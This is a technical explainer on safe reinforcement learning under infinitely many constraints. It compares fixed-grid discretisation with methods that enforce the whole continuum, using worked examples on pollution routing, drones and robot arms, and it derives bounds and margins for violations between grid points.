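# Safe reinforcement learning with infinitely many constraints: fixed grids compared with methods that keep the whole continuum

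## Constraints that must hold at every point of a continuous set

Safe reinforcement learning trains a program to make a sequence of decisions well while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. Most of the literature considers a short list of limits, such as caps on collisions per run, energy use and wear. Other requirements must hold at infinitely many points. For example, a ship's pollution should stay below a set level at every place in a bay. The usual practice is to enforce the limit only on a finite grid of places, which leaves it unenforced between grid points. A smaller and more recent body of work tries to take every point of the continuum into account during training.

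### Policies, costs and a finite list of limits

At each step the program, or agent, observes a state $s$ (say, the ship's position), takes an action $a$ (a heading) and receives a number $r(s,a)$, the reward. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting: $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so the value of a policy is

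$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the expectation averages over the starting state, the policy's own random choices and the environment's responses. Discounting looks like impatience, but Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, give it another reading. Up to a constant factor, the discounted total equals the plain total of a run that carries on after each step with probability $\gamma$.

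Replacing the reward with a cost $c(s,a)$ in the same formula gives the expected cumulative cost $J_c(\pi)$. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of maximising $J(\pi)$ while keeping finitely many such costs below their limits. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and calls it the prevalent formalism of the field.

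The best policy in a CMDP may have to choose its actions at random. Suppose a machine has one state and two actions. Running fast earns a reward of 1 and causes 1 unit of wear, while running slow earns nothing and causes no wear. With $\gamma=0.9$ the discount weights add up to 10, so a machine that always runs fast accumulates 10 units of discounted wear. If the limit is 4, always running fast exceeds it and always running slow earns nothing. Running fast with probability 0.4 at every step meets the limit exactly and earns 4, in expectation.

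### From a list to a continuum

Zhang, Peng and colleagues, in *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, replaced the list by a continuous family. Let $Y$ be a compact index set, meaning a closed and bounded region of ordinary space such as an interval or a square. Each point $y$ of $Y$ has its own cost function $c_y$ and its own limit $u_y$, and the problem becomes

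$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_y}(\pi)\le u_y\ \text{ for all } y\in Y.$$

If $Y$ is finite, this is an ordinary CMDP. The violation at $y$ is $g_\pi(y)=J_{c_y}(\pi)-u_y$, which is positive when the policy breaks the constraint at $y$. The worst violation is the largest value of $g_\pi$ over $Y$, and a policy satisfies every constraint exactly when its worst violation is zero or less.

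The most natural index for a continuous set of constraints is location. *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of earlier work, introduces a ship-routing task in which the sea is the unit square. A ship at position $s$ adds pollution $c_y(s)=e^{-20\|y-s\|}$ at location $y$. The pollution limit at $y$ is $u_y=0.015+0.005\,e^{20\|y-z\|}$, where $z$ is a protected habitat. This limit is 0.02 at the habitat and about 110 at a distance of half a unit. The constraint applies at every point of the square, including water that the ship never enters.

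Nobody can list in advance which places will matter, because the place where the limit is exceeded moves with the route, and the route changes throughout training. Suppose the ship passes 0.22 units from the habitat. That step adds about 0.012 at the habitat, which is within the limit of 0.02, but it adds 1 to the water directly beneath the ship, where the limit is about 0.42. A planner who checked only the habitat might miss this violation.

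Some requirements set a minimum instead of a maximum. In *Exchange Policy Optimization Algorithm for Semi-Infinite Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a crop-spraying aircraft that must deliver at least a certain dose to every point of a field. Reversing the sign of both dose and threshold turns this minimum into a maximum, which is the standard form.

The index can also be a quantity that the designer does not know. *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an underwater drone. Here $y$ stands for the current, salinity and temperature of the water, $c_y(s,a)$ for the energy that an action uses in those conditions, and $u_y$ for the energy the drone can spend and still get home. One policy has to stay within the budget for every $y$ that the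 designer thinks possible. The unknown parameter enters the costs and the limits, but the transition law $P$ is the same for every $y$, so the model can represent a current that drains the battery faster but not one that carries the drone off course.

Zhang and colleagues give the general form for constraints indexed by time, with $Y=[0,T]$, but no worked example. A drone that must stay within an altitude corridor, an example from the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues, can serve as one. The state includes the current time, and $c_y$ is 1 if the drone is outside the corridor at time $y$ and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, $J_{c_y}(\pi)$ is the probability that the drone is outside the corridor at time $y$, and $u_y$ is the upper limit on that probability for each moment of the flight. A controller that acts in discrete steps produces only finitely many such moments, so the index set is a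 continuum only if the constraint also covers the altitude between steps.

Finally, the index can be the agent's starting state. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, object that an ordinary CMDP averages its cost over starting states, so a policy can be dangerous from some states if low costs from other states offset the high ones. They require the expected cumulative cost to stay below the limit from each starting state separately. The index here changes where the run begins but not the cost function, so this formulation falls just outside Zhang and colleagues' definition, though the problem has the same structure.

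It also brings a complication, because from some states no policy is safe. In the emergency-braking task of Ma and colleagues, a car can slow by at most 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid an obstacle 30 metres away. Their requirement therefore covers only feasible states, those from which at least one policy is safe, and the agent does not know at the start which states are feasible.

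### The linear program behind the problem

When the states and actions are finite in number and the transition law is known, the problem becomes a linear program: the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints. This is not obvious, since $J$ is not linear in the policy. A change of behaviour in one state alters how often the agent visits all the others. The way round the difficulty is to choose the visits directly. The occupancy measure of a policy,

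$$\nu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a),$$

is the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Every expected cumulative cost is then a weighted sum of these shares:

$$J_{c_y}(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\nu_\pi(s,a)\,c_y(s,a).$$

Not every table of shares belongs to a policy, because the time spent in a state has to match the time flowing into it. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, the condition is

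$$\sum_a\nu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}P(s|s',a)\,\nu(s',a)\quad\text{for every } s.$$

Any non-negative table that satisfies these equations does come from a policy, and dividing recovers it: $\pi(a|s)=\nu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\nu(s,a')$. So the designer can forget about $\pi$ for the moment and solve

$$\max_{\nu\ge0}\ \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,c_y(s,a)\le u_y\ \text{ for all } y\in Y,$$

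together with the flow equations. For the machine with two speeds, the shares are 0.4 for fast and 0.6 for slow, and the limit on wear is the single inequality $10\,\nu(\text{fast})\le4$.

The problem is called semi-infinite because it has finitely many unknowns, one for each pair of state and action, but infinitely many inequalities. For example, in two variables, the inequalities $x_1\cos y+x_2\sin y\le1$, one for each angle $y$, together describe a disc. Any finite selection of them that encloses a bounded region describes a polygon whose corners stick out of the disc. A standard linear programming solver can handle the polygon but not the disc's infinitely many inequalities, and Zhang and colleagues note that no all-purpose solver exists for linear semi-infinite programs.

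Semi-infinite programming is an older field with decades of partial methods for such constraints. It has been used in signal processing, finance, stochastic control and engineering design, and Zhang and colleagues describe themselves as the first to bring its tools to constrained reinforcement learning. One of their test problems, switching between sewage outfalls so that no place in a region gets too much pollution, goes back to a 1972 paper on air-quality standards.

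The linear program is practical only for small problems. With a continuous state space, researchers usually represent the policy by a neural network with parameters $\theta$. The problem is still semi-infinite because it has finitely many parameters and infinitely many constraints. However, $J$ and $J_{c_y}$ are no longer linear, or even convex, in $\theta$, so guarantees that rely on convexity may not hold.

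### Four things that "safe" can mean

Claims about such policies often use the same word for four different conditions on the violation $g_\pi$. In the table, $w$ is a positive weighting over $Y$ that integrates to 1, such as the uniform weighting.

| Claim | Condition | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe at the grid points | $g_\pi(y_i)\le0$ for a finite list $y_1,\dots,y_N$ | Violations between the points |
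| Safe on average over $Y$ | $\int_Y g_\pi(y)\,w(y)\,dy\le0$ | A large violation in one area, offset by slack in another |
| Safe at almost every $y$ | $g_\pi(y)\le0$ except on a set of zero weight | Violations at isolated points, or along a line in a plane |
| Safe at every $y$ up to a tolerance | $g_\pi(y)\le\eta$ for all $y\in Y$ | A violation of up to $\eta$ anywhere |

The average is by far the weakest of these as a safety requirement. Suppose a ship stays 0.1 below the limit over nine tenths of a bay and exceeds it by 0.5 over the rest. Its average violation is $-0.04$, so it passes even though it exceeds the limit in a tenth of the bay.

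Safety at almost every $y$ usually implies safety at every $y$. If $g_\pi$ is continuous in $y$, a violation at one point extends to a small neighbourhood, which has positive weight, so the policy would not be safe at almost every $y$. Zhang and colleagues make the stronger assumption that costs and limits change at no more than a fixed rate as $y$ moves (a Lipschitz condition), which the pollution examples easily satisfy. The argument is less reliable when the index is the starting state, because the expected cost of a crash can jump from low to high as a car crosses the line between just able and just unable to stop.

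Theorems about continuum methods typically guarantee safety at every $y$ up to a tolerance, which bounds the worst violation. Whether that tolerance is small depends on the limit. Zhang, Yang and colleagues set the tolerance to $\eta=0.01$ in their version of the ship task, where the limit at the protected habitat is 0.02. A policy could therefore pollute the habitat 50% above its limit and still count as safe within the tolerance, though the policies they trained may do better.

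### Every index is not every run

Each $J_{c_y}$ is an average over runs. If $C_y$ is the cumulative cost at $y$ in a single run, then satisfying the constraint at every $y$ limits $\mathbb{E}[C_y]$ for each $y$ separately, but does not put the same limit on $\mathbb{E}[\sup_y C_y]$, the average of each run's worst cost, which can be much higher.

A ship's policy can satisfy every constraint in the family in expectation even though every voyage breaks a limit somewhere. Suppose the ship passes north or south of the habitat with equal probability, and either route deposits one and a half times the pollution limit at some place on its own side. Each of those places then receives three quarters of the limit in expectation, provided the opposite route adds almost nothing there. Whether this matters depends on the harm. Pollution builds up over hundreds of voyages, so its expectation is close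 to what a regulator cares about. Expectation is less suitable for limiting an underwater drone's battery use, because the drone is lost the first time its battery runs out.

Experiments with a single cost show the same gap between the average and the bad runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, evaluated five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per run. The worst tenth of runs had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average, so they are weak evidence that an average can mislead. The clearest example is constrained policy optimisation (CPO) on one of the tasks, where the mean cost was 19, within the budget, but the worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

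Researchers who want to limit more than an average need a different constraint. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a model with a hard cost limit at every step, whereas Ma and colleagues use "statewise" in a different sense. Paternain and colleagues require the whole trajectory to stay inside a safe set with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is stricter than capping the probability of being outside the set at each moment separately. If a drone has a 1% chance of being outside its corridor at each of 100 moments, every flight may stray exactly once.

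In a theorem about learning, the probability instead describes the training procedure, which may draw an unlucky sample of data. Zhang and colleagues call an algorithm $(\epsilon,\delta)$-optimal if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it returns a policy whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best and whose violation is at most $\epsilon$ at every $y$. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives a guarantee that holds with high probability over the randomness of learning, but the guarantee still limits expected cost.

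## What a finite grid guarantees and what it misses

A fixed-grid method picks finitely many points $y_1,\dots,y_N$ of $Y$ before training and enforces $J_{c_{y_i}}(\pi)\le u_{y_i}$ only at those points, which leaves an ordinary CMDP with $N$ constraints. Zhang and colleagues call this naive discretisation. How well it works depends on how much a policy that satisfies the constraints at neighbouring grid points can violate the constraints between them, which in some problems is very little.

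### Dropping constraints can only raise the reward

Any policy that is safe on all of $Y$ is also safe on the grid, because the grid is part of $Y$. Dropping the other constraints therefore admits extra policies and excludes none, which makes the grid problem a relaxation of the original. Let $J^*$ be the highest reward of any policy that is safe at every $y$, and $J^*_N$ the highest reward when only the $N$ grid constraints apply. Then $J^*_N\ge J^*$, because a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller.

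If the inequality is strict, the grid-optimal policy earns more than $J^*$, the most that any policy safe everywhere can earn, so it must violate a constraint somewhere off the grid. Anyone who compares a coarse grid with a fine one by reward alone will tend to prefer the coarse one, even though its higher reward may come from violating constraints.

Equal rewards do not prove that the policy is safe, though. Maximising $x_1$ over the earlier disc, defined by $x_1\cos y+x_2\sin y\le1$ for every angle $y$, gives the optimum $(1,0)$. A grid of twelve equally spaced angles, including zero, replaces the disc with a twelve-sided polygon. Every point on the polygon's vertical side at $x_1=1$ is optimal for the grid problem, so a linear programming solver may well return a corner, such as $(1,\,0.27)$. That corner has the correct objective value but violates the constraint at 15 degrees by 0.035.

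Turan, Jäschke and Kannan (2023) note in *Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* that most global methods for these problems use a finite set of indices to bound the true optimum. In a CMDP, the relaxation's optimum $J^*_N$ is an upper bound on the reward of any safe policy. A designer who also has one policy known to be safe everywhere, with reward $J_0$, knows that $J^*$ lies between $J_0$ and $J^*_N$.

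Adding points to a grid while keeping the old ones can lower $J^*_N$ but never raise it. The worst violation, however, can increase, because a new constraint may make the policy's current behaviour suboptimal and push it towards another behaviour with a larger violation in a different gap between grid points.

### An example in one dimension

Let $Y=[0,1]$ and let the agent make a single decision, so that there is no discounting to follow. Action A pays 1 and costs

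$$c_y(A)=\max\big(0,\ 1-5\,|y-0.125|\big)$$

at index $y$. The cost has the shape of a tent: it peaks at 1 where $y=0.125$ and reaches zero at $y=0.325$, while on the other side the edge of $Y$ cuts it off at a height of 0.375. Idling pays nothing and costs nothing, and the limit is 0.6 at every $y$. A policy is then a single number $p$, the probability of taking A. Its reward is $p$, and its violation at $y$ is $p\,c_y(A)-0.6$.

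The violation is highest at the peak, where it equals $p-0.6$, so the true optimum is $p=0.6$. On a grid, only the grid point with the highest cost matters. If that cost is $\bar c$, the solution is $p=0.6/\bar c$, or $p=1$ if that ratio exceeds 1.

| Spacing | Grid points | Highest cost at a grid point | $p$ | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.125 | 9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
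| 0.1 | 11 | 0.875 | 0.686 | 0.086 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 0.875 | 0.686 | 0.086 |
| 0.025 | 41 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

With a spacing of 0.25, the grid points nearest the peak are 0 and 0.25, where A has a cost of 0.375. Always taking A ($p=1$) keeps the cost at these points below the limit of 0.6, so the grid constraints have no effect. The agent therefore always takes A and earns 1, while a safe policy could earn at most 0.6. Its policy exceeds the limit everywhere between $y=0.045$ and $y=0.205$.

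A spacing of 0.1 puts a point at 0.1, where A costs 0.875, so $p$ falls to $0.6/0.875\approx0.686$ and the violation is 0.086. Halving the spacing adds a point at 0.15, which is equally far from the peak and has the same cost, so nearly doubling the number of constraints changes neither the policy nor the violation. Halving it again adds a point at 0.125 and solves the problem exactly. The nine-point grid also solves it exactly, although it is coarser than both of the grids that leave a violation, and a single constraint at 0.125 would too.

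The example is rigged, of course, since the peak sits where round-numbered grids miss it. But optimisation itself tends to find the gaps. Seidel and Küfer (2019), in *An adaptive discretization method solving semi-infinite optimization problems*, give a problem with two variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in which the aim is to minimise $-x_1+\tfrac32x_2$ subject to

$$-y^2+2yx_1-x_2\le0\quad\text{for all } y\in[-1,1].$$

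The true solution is $(1/3,\,1/9)$, where the constraint at $y=1/3$ binds. If $a$ and $b$ are the grid points on either side of $1/3$, the solver returns $x_1=(a+b)/2$ and $x_2=ab$. This solution violates the constraint halfway between $a$ and $b$ by $((b-a)/2)^2$. No other choice of $x_1$ and $x_2$ that satisfies the constraints at $a$ and $b$ violates those between them by more. A grid that is fine enough for a typical policy that meets its constraints may therefore be too coarse for a trained one.

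The survey of semi-infinite programming by López and Still has a non-convex example in which one of the variables is a location in $[0,1]$. On an evenly spaced grid that includes both ends, every solution places this variable halfway between two grid points. No finite grid is exact for that problem, although the error shrinks with the square of the spacing. A ship that can choose its route has much the same freedom to pass between grid points.

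### How far a violation can rise between grid points

The Lipschitz condition that Zhang and colleagues assume implies a general bound. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which $c_y(s,a)$ or $u_y$ can change with $y$, for any state and action. Distance here is the max norm, the largest difference in any one coordinate. Let $\delta$ be the covering distance, the greatest distance from any point of $Y$ to its nearest grid point. If the grid is equally spaced on an interval and includes both endpoints, $\delta$ is half the spacing.

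Take any $y$ and its nearest grid point $y_i$. At each step of a run, the costs $c_y$ and $c_{y_i}$ differ by at most $L\delta$, so

$$\big|J_{c_y}(\pi)-J_{c_{y_i}}(\pi)\big|\le\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t L\delta=\frac{L\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The limits $u_y$ and $u_{y_i}$ also differ by at most $L\delta$. Adding the two gives

$$g_\pi(y)\le g_\pi(y_i)+\frac{L\delta}{1-\gamma}+L\delta\le L\Big(1+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)\delta,$$

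where the last step uses $g_\pi(y_i)\le0$. This holds for every policy that meets the grid constraints, whether or not it is optimal. If training leaves a violation of up to $\eta$ on the grid itself, $\eta$ goes on top.

With $L=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$ the bound is $11\delta$, so keeping it at or below 0.1 requires $\delta\le1/110$. To cover an interval of length 1 with the fewest points, cut it into equal cells and put a grid point at the centre of each. Since $N$ cells have a half-width of $1/(2N)$, this takes 55 points. In the max norm, each side of a square or cube also needs 55, so the count is $55^2=3{,}025$ in two dimensions, 166,375 in three and about 28 billion in six.

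A target of 0.1 is fairly strict, because the cumulative cost can reach 10 if a single step can cost 1. Dividing the bound by that maximum, $1/(1-\gamma)$, gives $L(2-\gamma)\delta$, so a longer horizon does not require a finer grid as long as the tolerance grows in proportion to the maximum. If the target stays at 0.1 while $\gamma$ rises to 0.99, the grid needs 505 points per dimension.

Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of iterations needed by SI-CRL, a continuum method that adds constraints as it finds them violated. This bound also grows exponentially with the dimension of $Y$. They acknowledge that SI-CRL is no better than a grid by this measure, but they found it far more efficient in experiments and suspect that the bound is loose.

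The grid bound is often loose too. In the tent example, $L=5$, there is one step and the limit is constant, so the bound reduces to $5\delta$. For the coarsest grid the bound is 0.625, while the true violation is 0.4. The bound is larger for the nine-point grid (0.31) than for the eleven-point grid (0.25), even though the nine-point grid is exact and the eleven-point grid is not. This happens because the outcome depends on where the points fall, which the bound doesn't account for beyond the covering distance.

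This looseness arises partly because a single constant $L$ has to cover all of $Y$, including places where no violation is possible. In the ship-routing task, the slope of the pollution limit is 0.1 at the habitat and about 2,200 at half a unit away. A grid designed for the larger slope would be extremely fine. But the limit half a unit away is so high that, with $\gamma=0.9$, no policy can accumulate even a tenth of that much pollution, so a designer can leave that part of the sea out of the grid.

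The worst case also requires the cost at every step of the run to rise at the full rate $L$ as $y$ moves in the same direction. When a policy visits many states, moving $y$ usually raises the cost of some visits and lowers the cost of others, so the changes partly cancel in the sum.

### Smooth peaks and the edges of the index set

The bound improves a great deal if the violation is a smooth function of $y$, because a smooth peak is flat at the top. Suppose the worst index $y^*$ lies in the interior of $Y$, and the second derivative of $g_\pi$ in any direction is at most $\kappa$ in size. The slope at $y^*$ is zero. If $\delta$ now measures straight-line distance, Taylor's theorem gives, for the nearest grid point $y_i$,

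$$g_\pi(y_i)\ge g_\pi(y^*)-\tfrac12\kappa\,\delta^2.$$

The grid constraint makes the left side zero or less, so the worst violation is at most $\tfrac12\kappa\delta^2$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature and $\delta$ is the covering distance. In the problem from Seidel and Küfer, the curvature is 2 and $\delta$ is half the gap, so the bound is $((b-a)/2)^2$, which equals the actual violation.

Suppose costs and limits have a curvature of at most 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the same addition as before gives $\kappa=11$. Keeping the violation to at most 0.1 then takes 5 points on the interval, 49 on the square and about 1.8 million in six dimensions, compared with 55, 3,025 and 28 billion in the earlier count. The number of points still grows exponentially with dimension, but tightening the tolerance adds far fewer points. Dividing the tolerance by 100 multiplies the points per dimension by about 10,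 compared with 100 under the Lipschitz bound.

These counts assume a grid that includes the edges and corners of $Y$. The slope need not be zero at a worst index on the boundary, so a grid without boundary points can again miss the worst value by an amount proportional to $\delta$. The grid of cell centres, which needs the fewest points under the Lipschitz bound, has no points on the boundary.

In a test problem discussed by Turan and colleagues, leaving an endpoint off the grid leads to a large constraint violation. The goal is to maximize a single variable $x$ subject to a constraint for every $y$ in $[2,6]$, and the constraint at $y=2$ alone determines the true optimum, $x=2$. A grid of four cell centres starts at $y=2.5$ and so omits that constraint. The solution then rises to about $x=2.48$ and violates the constraint at $y=2$ by an amount that is also about 2.48, because the constraint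 function rises very steeply.

Smoothness does not always hold. The tent has a kink at its peak, and the ship's pollution, $e^{-20\|y-s\|}$, has one directly beneath the ship. If the grid spacing is 0.1 and the ship sits in the middle of a grid square, it adds 1 unit of pollution to the water below it but only 0.24 at the nearest grid points. Averaging over many ship positions can round off such a peak, but the peak stays sharp if the policy keeps the ship in one place for much of the time.

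### How fast the error shrinks as the grid gets finer

The boundary also matters in the main theorem on grid refinement. Georg Still (2001), in *Discretization in semi-infinite programming*, showed that the rate at which the grid solution approaches the true solution $x^*$ depends on whether the grid includes boundary points of the index set in a specific way, and on how sharply the objective worsens around $x^*$. A solution is strict of order $p$ if moving to any nearby feasible point $x$ worsens the objective by at least $q\|x-x^*\|^p$, for some $q>0$. The corner of a polygon typically has order 1, and the point $(1,0)$ on the disc has order 2.

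The result also requires a constraint qualification, namely some direction in which all the constraints that bind at the solution become slack at once. For a convex problem, this is equivalent to having one point that satisfies every constraint strictly (Still, 2005, *On Some Topics in Semi-Infinite Programming*). In a CMDP with known transitions, written as a linear program, this means that some policy satisfies the constraint strictly at every $y$.

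In *Copositive Programming via Semi-Infinite Optimization*, Ahmed, Dür and Still (2013) restate the boundary condition, which requires the grid to cover the index set's boundary parts of every dimension. For a cube, the corners, edges, faces and interior each need their own grid. The table gives the rates up to constant factors, for small enough $\delta$. The faster rates need constraint functions that are smooth in $y$.

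| Quantity | Any grid | Grid that covers every part of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Worst violation | $\delta$ | $\delta^2$ |
| Excess reward | $\delta$ | $\delta^2$ |
| Distance to a solution of order 1 | $\delta$ | $\delta^2$ |
| Distance to a solution of order 2 | $\sqrt\delta$ | $\delta$ |

The disc behaves as the right-hand column describes, because a full circle of angles has no boundary. Going from 12 angles to 24 cuts the worst violation to about a quarter, from 0.035 to 0.009, and the distance to the true solution to about half, from 0.27 to 0.13.

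All of these rates are upper bounds with unspecified constants, so they do not guarantee that any particular refinement will help. In the tent example, refining the grid from 0.1 to 0.05 does not. Explicit constants are possible when the constraint has a simple form. Ahmed and colleagues show that if the constraint is quadratic in the index, with a coefficient matrix $F$ that depends on the solution, the violation is at most $\tfrac12\|F\|d^2$, where $d$ is the greatest distance between neighbouring grid points. Anyone who has solved the grid problem can compute this bound.

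The room to spare is what ties the excess reward to the violation. Suppose the grid-optimal policy has a worst violation $V>0$, and a second policy with reward $J_0$ stays at least $\sigma$ below the limit at every $y$. At the start of each run, choose the second policy with probability $\lambda=V/(V+\sigma)$ and the grid-optimal one otherwise. The expected violation at any $y$ is then at most

$$(1-\lambda)V-\lambda\sigma=0.$$

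The mixture is safe everywhere in expectation and gives up $\lambda(J^*_N-J_0)$ in reward. Since $J^*$ is at least the mixture's reward, the excess $J^*_N-J^*$ is at most that amount and shrinks at least as fast as $V$. In the tent example with a spacing of 0.05, idling has $\sigma=0.6$, so $\lambda=1/8$ and the mixture takes A with probability 0.6, which is the true optimum. Ahmed and colleagues use the same idea when they move a grid solution slightly towards a strictly feasible point. The repair needs $V$ or an upper bound on it, and a loose bound gives up more reward than necessary.

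### Gaps between time steps

When the index is time, the grid is often the set of times at which the controller checks the constraint. Suppose a drone must stay below a ceiling and its software checks the altitude every 0.2 seconds, so that every moment of the flight is within 0.1 seconds of a check. If the drone climbs or sinks at no more than 5 metres per second, it can pass two consecutive checks and still rise up to 0.5 metres above the ceiling between them. This is the Lipschitz bound, with $L$ equal to the maximum vertical speed. If its vertical acceleration is also at most 5 metres per second squared, the curvature bound applies, because the vertical speed is zero at the highest point between the checks. The drone can then exceed the ceiling by at most 2.5 centimetres.

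Neither bound holds for the all-or-nothing cost in the earlier altitude example, because that cost jumps as time passes. The probability of being outside the permitted altitudes can be 0 at every check and 1 halfway between checks. The designer can avoid this by using the number of metres above the ceiling as the cost.

In *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?*, Foland, Cohn and colleagues (2025) describe the same gap in a policy trained by imitation to control two robot arms carrying a box between their grippers. The grippers must keep a constant position and orientation relative to each other, or the arms may drop the box or pull it apart. The policy predicts the next 16 commands at a time, and the control system executes the first eight, filling in the joint angles between them by linear interpolation. Foland and colleagues note that the interpolated commands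 might break the constraint even where the predicted ones meet it, and they evaluate the constraint only at the predicted commands.

The trouble arises because the joint angles that hold the grippers in a fixed relation form a curved surface, and a straight line between two points on that surface generally leaves it. On a circle of radius $R$, the midpoint of a short chord of length $\ell$ lies about $\ell^2/(8R)$ from the circle. This is again half the curvature times the square of the covering distance, with $\kappa=1/R$ and $\delta=\ell/2$. At the same speed, doubling the command rate would cut the deviation to about a quarter.

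Foland and colleagues ask how well the policy itself has learned the constraint, so it makes sense to check only its predictions. That check would be a poor safety test for the moving arms. A better test is not hard to build, because the eight commands determine every interpolated command between them, and software can check any number of those before the arms move.

### What a grid gains

A finite grid reduces the problem to an ordinary CMDP. Any CMDP algorithm can solve it, including the standard ones practitioners already use and have debugged, and nobody has to write a search over $Y$. The constraints also stay the same across runs and throughout training. Two teams that use the same grid are therefore working on the same problem, and a regulator or an engineer can read the list of constraints and object to it.

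Refining the grid also works eventually in a CMDP with finitely many states and actions. If the constraints are continuous in $y$ and the covering distance goes to zero, the grid solutions approach the set of true solutions and their rewards approach the true optimum. This follows from a theorem in López and Still's survey, which applies because the occupancy shares are non-negative and add up to 1, so the set of candidate solutions is bounded. Grids can fail badly when this set is unbounded. The survey gives a linear problem with an optimal value of zero in which every grid that omits one particular index has no optimum, because the objective can fall without limit. For a neural-network policy, the theory gives weaker assurance, since it concerns exact solutions of the grid problem and training may stop at a poor solution.

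In principle, the grid can be small. For convex problems that satisfy a condition like the one on room to spare, López and Still report that some finite set of constraints, no larger than the number of variables, gives exactly the right optimal value. For a CMDP with 20 states and 5 actions, that means at most 100 constraints, whatever the dimension of $Y$. However, the theorem does not show how to find these constraints, and getting the right value does not guarantee a safe policy. On the disc, the single constraint at angle zero gives the right value but leaves $x_2$ unrestricted.

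Without that knowledge, the designer has to cover the whole index set uniformly. By Still's estimate, the work of solving the grid problem with an interior-point method, a standard technique for linear programs, grows roughly as the cube of the number of grid points. Halving the covering distance would therefore multiply the work by 8 in one dimension, by 64 in two and by about 260,000 in six. According to the NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimisation, discretisation methods are efficient only when the index has few dimensions.

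Zhang and colleagues attribute the inefficiency to lost information. The designer knows that neighbouring constraints are nearly the same but uses this only to choose the grid spacing. The CMDP solver then treats them as $N$ unrelated constraints.

Solving the grid problem also does not show whether the policy is safe between the points. Checking this requires maximising $g_\pi(y)$ over all of $Y$, a global search that Still names as the main reason why semi-infinite problems are harder than finite ones. With a fixed grid, the designer can postpone this search until after training. If the cost functions are known, the designer can estimate $J_{c_y}(\pi)$ for any number of indices from the same recorded runs, so the final check can use a far finer grid than the solver could have enforced.

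## Making a finite set safe: margins and random samples

A designer can keep a finite list of constraints and still get a guarantee about the whole continuum. One way is to add a margin, making the limits on the grid stricter than the real ones by enough to cover anything that can happen between the points. Another is to choose the indices at random, which limits the share of constraints that the policy is likely to break. Either way, the training problem remains an ordinary CMDP.

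### Stricter limits on the grid

By the Lipschitz bound, the violation at any index is at most

$$m=L\Big(1+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)\delta$$

higher than the violation at the nearest grid point. Suppose the designer subtracts $m$ from every grid limit, so that the constraints become $J_{c_{y_i}}(\pi)\le u_{y_i}-m$. Any policy that meets them has $g_\pi(y_i)\le-m$ at each grid point, and therefore $g_\pi(y)\le-m+m=0$ at every $y$. This holds however the designer found the policy. If training misses the stricter limits by up to $\eta$, the worst violation over the whole of $Y$ is at most $\eta$.

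In the tent example the margin is $5\delta$.

| Spacing | Margin | Stricter limit | Highest cost at a grid point | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.625 | −0.025 | 0.375 | no solution |
| 0.125 | 0.3125 | 0.2875 | 1 | 0.288 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.475 | 0.875 | 0.543 |
| 0.025 | 0.0625 | 0.5375 | 1 | 0.538 |

Every policy in the table is safe at every index but earns less than the true optimum of 0.6. With a spacing of 0.25, the margin exceeds the limit, so no policy can meet the constraints, not even idling, which has zero cost at every index. The nine-point grid, which was exact without a margin, now earns less than half the optimum. Going from 21 points to 41 even lowers the reward slightly, because only the finer grid has a point at the peak.

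Mixing two policies, which earlier repaired a grid solution, also bounds this loss. If a policy with reward $J_0$ stays at least $\sigma\ge m$ below the limit at every $y$, then choosing it with probability $m/\sigma$ and the true optimum otherwise satisfies the stricter constraints. The best policy under the margin therefore gives up at most

$$\frac{m}{\sigma}\,(J^*-J_0).$$

Schmid and Poursanidis (2021), in *Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations*, prove a more general result for convex constraints. When the objective is Lipschitz, the loss shrinks at least in proportion to the margin.

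The bound indicates how fine the grid has to be. For example, if $L=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a policy has slack $\sigma=0.1$, a margin of 0.1 needs 55 grid points per dimension. With a margin that large, however, the bound allows a loss as large as $J^*-J_0$. Guaranteeing a loss of at most a tenth of that takes 550 points on an interval and 302,500 on a square.

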